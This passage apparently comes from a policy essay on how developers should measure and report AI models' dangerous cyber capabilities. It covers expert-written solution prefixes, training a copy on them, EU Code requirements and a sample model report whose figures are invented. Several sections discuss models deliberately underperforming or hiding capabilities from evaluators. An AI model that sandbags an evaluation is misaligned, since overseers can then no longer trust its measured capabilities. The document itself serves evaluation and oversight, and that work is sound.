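| An AI acting alone | 0% for the original model; 35% and 5% for the trained copy | Only if the AI is the trained copy |

#### A novice

A novice can't write the expert's openings but may be able to copy them. If someone publishes them, the 60% also applies to novices on those 100 tasks and on any other computer where the same opening works. But some services don't let users write the beginning of the model's answer, so novices can't use the openings there.

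The unaided score also leaves out the novice's contribution, such as supplying passwords, noticing obvious mistakes or asking again. Having novices attempt the tasks with and without the model would be a more direct measurement. If the laboratory later publishes the weights, a novice could download a copy that experts have trained. The 35% score would then apply to targets like those in the training set, and the 5% score to new ones.

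#### An expert team

For experts, the question is how much work the model saves them. Suppose they write an opening, let the model try to finish, and do the rest themselves if it fails. If the model's attempt costs them no time, then:

share of time saved = aided score × (1 − opening's share of the time)

A model setup can have a higher aided score and still save experts less work. Suppose the time experts spend on a break-in is proportional to how much of it they write. If they write the first 40% and the model then succeeds 60% of the time, they save 36% of their work on average. If they write the first 80% and the model then succeeds 95% of the time, they save only 19%.

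If an expert team also trains the model, the most relevant number is the trained copy's success rate with new prefixes, which the laboratory didn't measure. The team would have no reason to stop helping after training, so it would write a new prefix for each new target and give it to the trained copy. The laboratory should therefore measure this rate on a third set of tasks. It shouldn't use the held-out tasks for this until it has finished measuring unaided success on them.

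The experts need access to the weights, or to a fine-tuning service that allows this kind of training. A laboratory that keeps its weights private still has to consider theft, which the Code lists as a source of risk. It should also compare its own effort with the effort attackers could put in. A state-backed team could probably match 500 hours of expert work, but a small criminal group might not.

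#### An AI acting alone

The score that matters is the unaided score of the weights being run. For the released model, that is 0%, and the scores after training belong to a different model. An unaided test can still allow access to human work. If the released model will have a search tool, the test should include one, because an agent with web access could find a published account of an attack and follow it.

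If the laboratory suspects the original model of hiding a capability, it also needs the scores after training and those of a comparison model.

The trained copy is itself a hazard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes frontier training without live internet access as the responsible approach. The same precaution makes sense when testing a prefix-trained copy, and the laboratory should protect or delete the copy's weights afterwards.

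### What current rules require

The Code requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. They must minimise the risk of underestimating the model and of the model deceiving the evaluators, for example by underperforming on purpose. The Code gives fine-tuning as an example of such a method, and its elicitation rules do not distinguish between bringing out a capability and teaching one. It appears to permit training with prefixes, and could require it when the relevant attackers could do it themselves. Matching those attackers is only a minimum, so a developer may test with more help than any attacker would have, but should then say so.

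Developers that sign the Code must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put the model on the market. The report describes how they elicited the model and how its scores compare across versions and test settings. It also contains at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In a prefix test, these samples would be much more useful if the developer marked where the expert's text ends and the model's begins. The public may see much less, because the Code asks developers to publish only summaries, and only as necessary.

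Unlabelled aided scores could also undermine one of the Code's exemptions. A developer may skip some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. If the earlier model scored 60% with prefixes and the new one scores 20% without them, the new model looks safer even though it may be far more capable.

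OpenAI tests with its most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and its best software for guiding the model through a task. It treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. This is sensible for an unaided score but would be a mistake for the 60%, which depended on an expert's help. These rules date from April 2025 and may change, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

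Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out protocols for severe risks from powerful models, and the company commits on its web page about *The Frontier Safety Framework* to detecting when a model reaches dangerous capability levels. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on elicitation, and the report's part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks has one on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A prefix-trained score would fit in either section.

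The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares Anthropic's published tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the Code's elicitation rules. Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and some pass@5 scores in CBRN tests. These methods give the model more tokens or more attempts, but no part of the solution.

No known system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests, includes a score from training on prefixes. This is only weak evidence that developers don't use the method, because they could describe such training simply as fine-tuning.

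### What a reporting standard would add

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, but they expect it to extend fairly easily to fields such as cybersecurity. For many items, the standard sets a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit.

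Several of its requirements apply directly to prefixes. A report has to identify the model version the developer tested. If that version isn't the one released, the report must also estimate how far the two differ in capability to get full credit. For a prefix-trained copy of the released model, comparing unaided scores before and after training gives this estimate.

Under the standard, reports should also give the elicitation method, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions. For prefixes, the natural alternatives are shorter prefixes, no prefix, and a control prefix. Reports should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether the developer registered in advance the conditions under which it would change its conclusion. That would make it harder to choose the threat after seeing the scores.

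McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to describe notable disagreements over what the results mean. People will often disagree about how to interpret a model that scores 60% with a prefix and 0% without one. If a reviewer wanted to count the 60% and the developer decided against it, the developer should tell readers about the disagreement.

Some details are too dangerous to publish. A working prefix for a real attack would help attackers, and a precise description of the step that unlocks success might too. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving this material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that body's statement in the report. The developer could still publish the prefix's length, the hours spent writing it and a general description of its content.

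A report can meet every requirement and still describe a poor test, because the standard covers only the reporting. For example, if every held-out task depends on the same trick as a training task, the test is still poor even if the report discloses all the scores.

### A model report entry

All numbers in this entry are invented. The entry describes a fuller version of the break-in tests, with 20 attempts per task for each score.

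| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Released model | The original weights, without prefix training |
| Tasks | 100 training tasks and 100 held-out tasks with no key step in common |
| Authors of the prefixes | Three professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission |
| Working time | 500 hours for 100 complete solutions, including 325 hours on the first 40% |
| Average length | First 40% of the solution: 600 tokens, or 900 bits under the original model |
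| Content | Identifies the vulnerable program in 81 tasks; contains a working exploit in none |
| Control prefix | Same length, with irrelevant commands in the right system: 0% success before training |
| Training | RL with the prefix masked and shortened during training |
| Unaided score, training tasks | 0% before, 35% after |
| Unaided score, held-out tasks | 0% before, 5% after |
| Comparison model, unaided, training tasks | 0% before, 31% after |
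| Comparison model, unaided, held-out tasks | 0% before, 4% after |

The working time is there because length can be a poor guide to effort. The experts spent 65% of their time on the first 40% of each solution, so an aided score of 60% saves them only about 21% of the work. If their effort had been even throughout, it would have saved 36%. The hours also show how demanding the method is. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and three experts working eight-hour days would need about 21 days just to write the solutions.

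How much the initial 0% rules out depends on the number of attempts. If all 2,000 attempts fail, the average success rate on these tasks is below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. If that limit also held for the 2,000 novices' targets, they would succeed at most about nine times a year, compared with up to 180 if each task had been attempted only once.

A second table gives the success rate at each prefix length and the shortest prefix that sufficed for each task. The developer has to define "sufficed" before the test, and here it means success in at least ten of the 20 attempts.

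| Prefix length | Success before training | Success after training | Tasks for which this was the shortest sufficient prefix, before training | Tasks for which this was the shortest sufficient prefix, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 35% | 0 | 33 |
| 10% | 1% | 48% | 0 | 12 |
| 20% | 6% | 71% | 4 | 25 |
| 30% | 22% | 86% | 20 | 18 |
| 40% | 60% | 93% | 38 | 9 |
| No tested length sufficed | – | – | 38 | 3 |

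The task counts show that the unaided score of 35% comes mostly from about a third of the tasks, which the trained copy solves reliably. A lower standard, such as one success in 20 attempts, would suit a threat where the attacker can keep trying, and shorter prefixes would be enough to meet it.

The comparison model's held-out score rose by 4 points and the tested model's by 5, so most of the improvement probably came from what the models learned from the training. But a narrow hidden capability might not show up in the held-out tasks.

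The developer could summarise the result like this:

> The model we are releasing completed none of these break-ins in 2,000 unaided attempts. When experts supplied the first 40% of the solution, it succeeded in 60% of attempts. We then trained a copy with these openings. When tested without them, the copy succeeded in 35% of attempts on the same tasks and 5% on held-out tasks. A comparison model that lacked these skills improved almost as much, so we believe the training taught the copy most of what it gained. We are not releasing the copy. A team with our model's weights and about 500 hours of expert work could probably produce something similar.

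The last sentence gives the conditions under which the 35% becomes relevant to an outside attacker. Without it, readers might dismiss the score because the copy is private, or assume that every user can access the copy.

### Wording for a run that never reaches zero

Suppose training had stalled instead. The copy succeeds from the first 20% of the solution on 70 of the 100 tasks but never succeeds unaided. It would be wrong to report that the copy "can do 80% of a break-in", because the first 20% may contain nearly all the difficulty. It would also be wrong to report that the copy can't break in without help. The developer could write:

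> We stopped training after 3,000 updates, the limit we had set in advance. On 70 of the 100 tasks, the copy succeeded in at least half of its attempts when we supplied the first 20% of the solution. It never succeeded in 2,000 unaided attempts. We conclude that the copy can often finish a break-in that an expert has begun. We do not know whether it cannot begin one, avoids beginning one, or would have learned to if we had shortened the prefix more gradually.

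The entry should also give the size of the last cut in bits, because a stall is much less surprising after a cut of 300 bits than after a cut of three. It should state whether the comparison model stalled at the same point. If a weaker comparison model learned to do without the prefix and the tested model didn't, the cuts were small enough for at least one model to learn from. That would make deliberate avoidance by the tested model a more plausible explanation, though the expert's approach might just have suited the comparison model better.

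A training run that stalls before the model can work without a prefix can still matter a great deal for the threat from experts. Before training, the model usually needed at least the first 40% of a solution, and afterwards 20% was often enough. A team of experts who can write that opening themselves can use the model even if it still needs a prefix, so the developer should estimate how much expert time the shorter opening saves.

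For an AI acting alone, the unaided score of zero is still the most relevant result. If the developer suspects deliberate underperformance, OpenAI's framework calls for an elicitation method that overcomes it or a conservative upper bound on the model's score without it. A stalled run provides neither, because the copy may be deliberately underperforming even with the 20% prefix.
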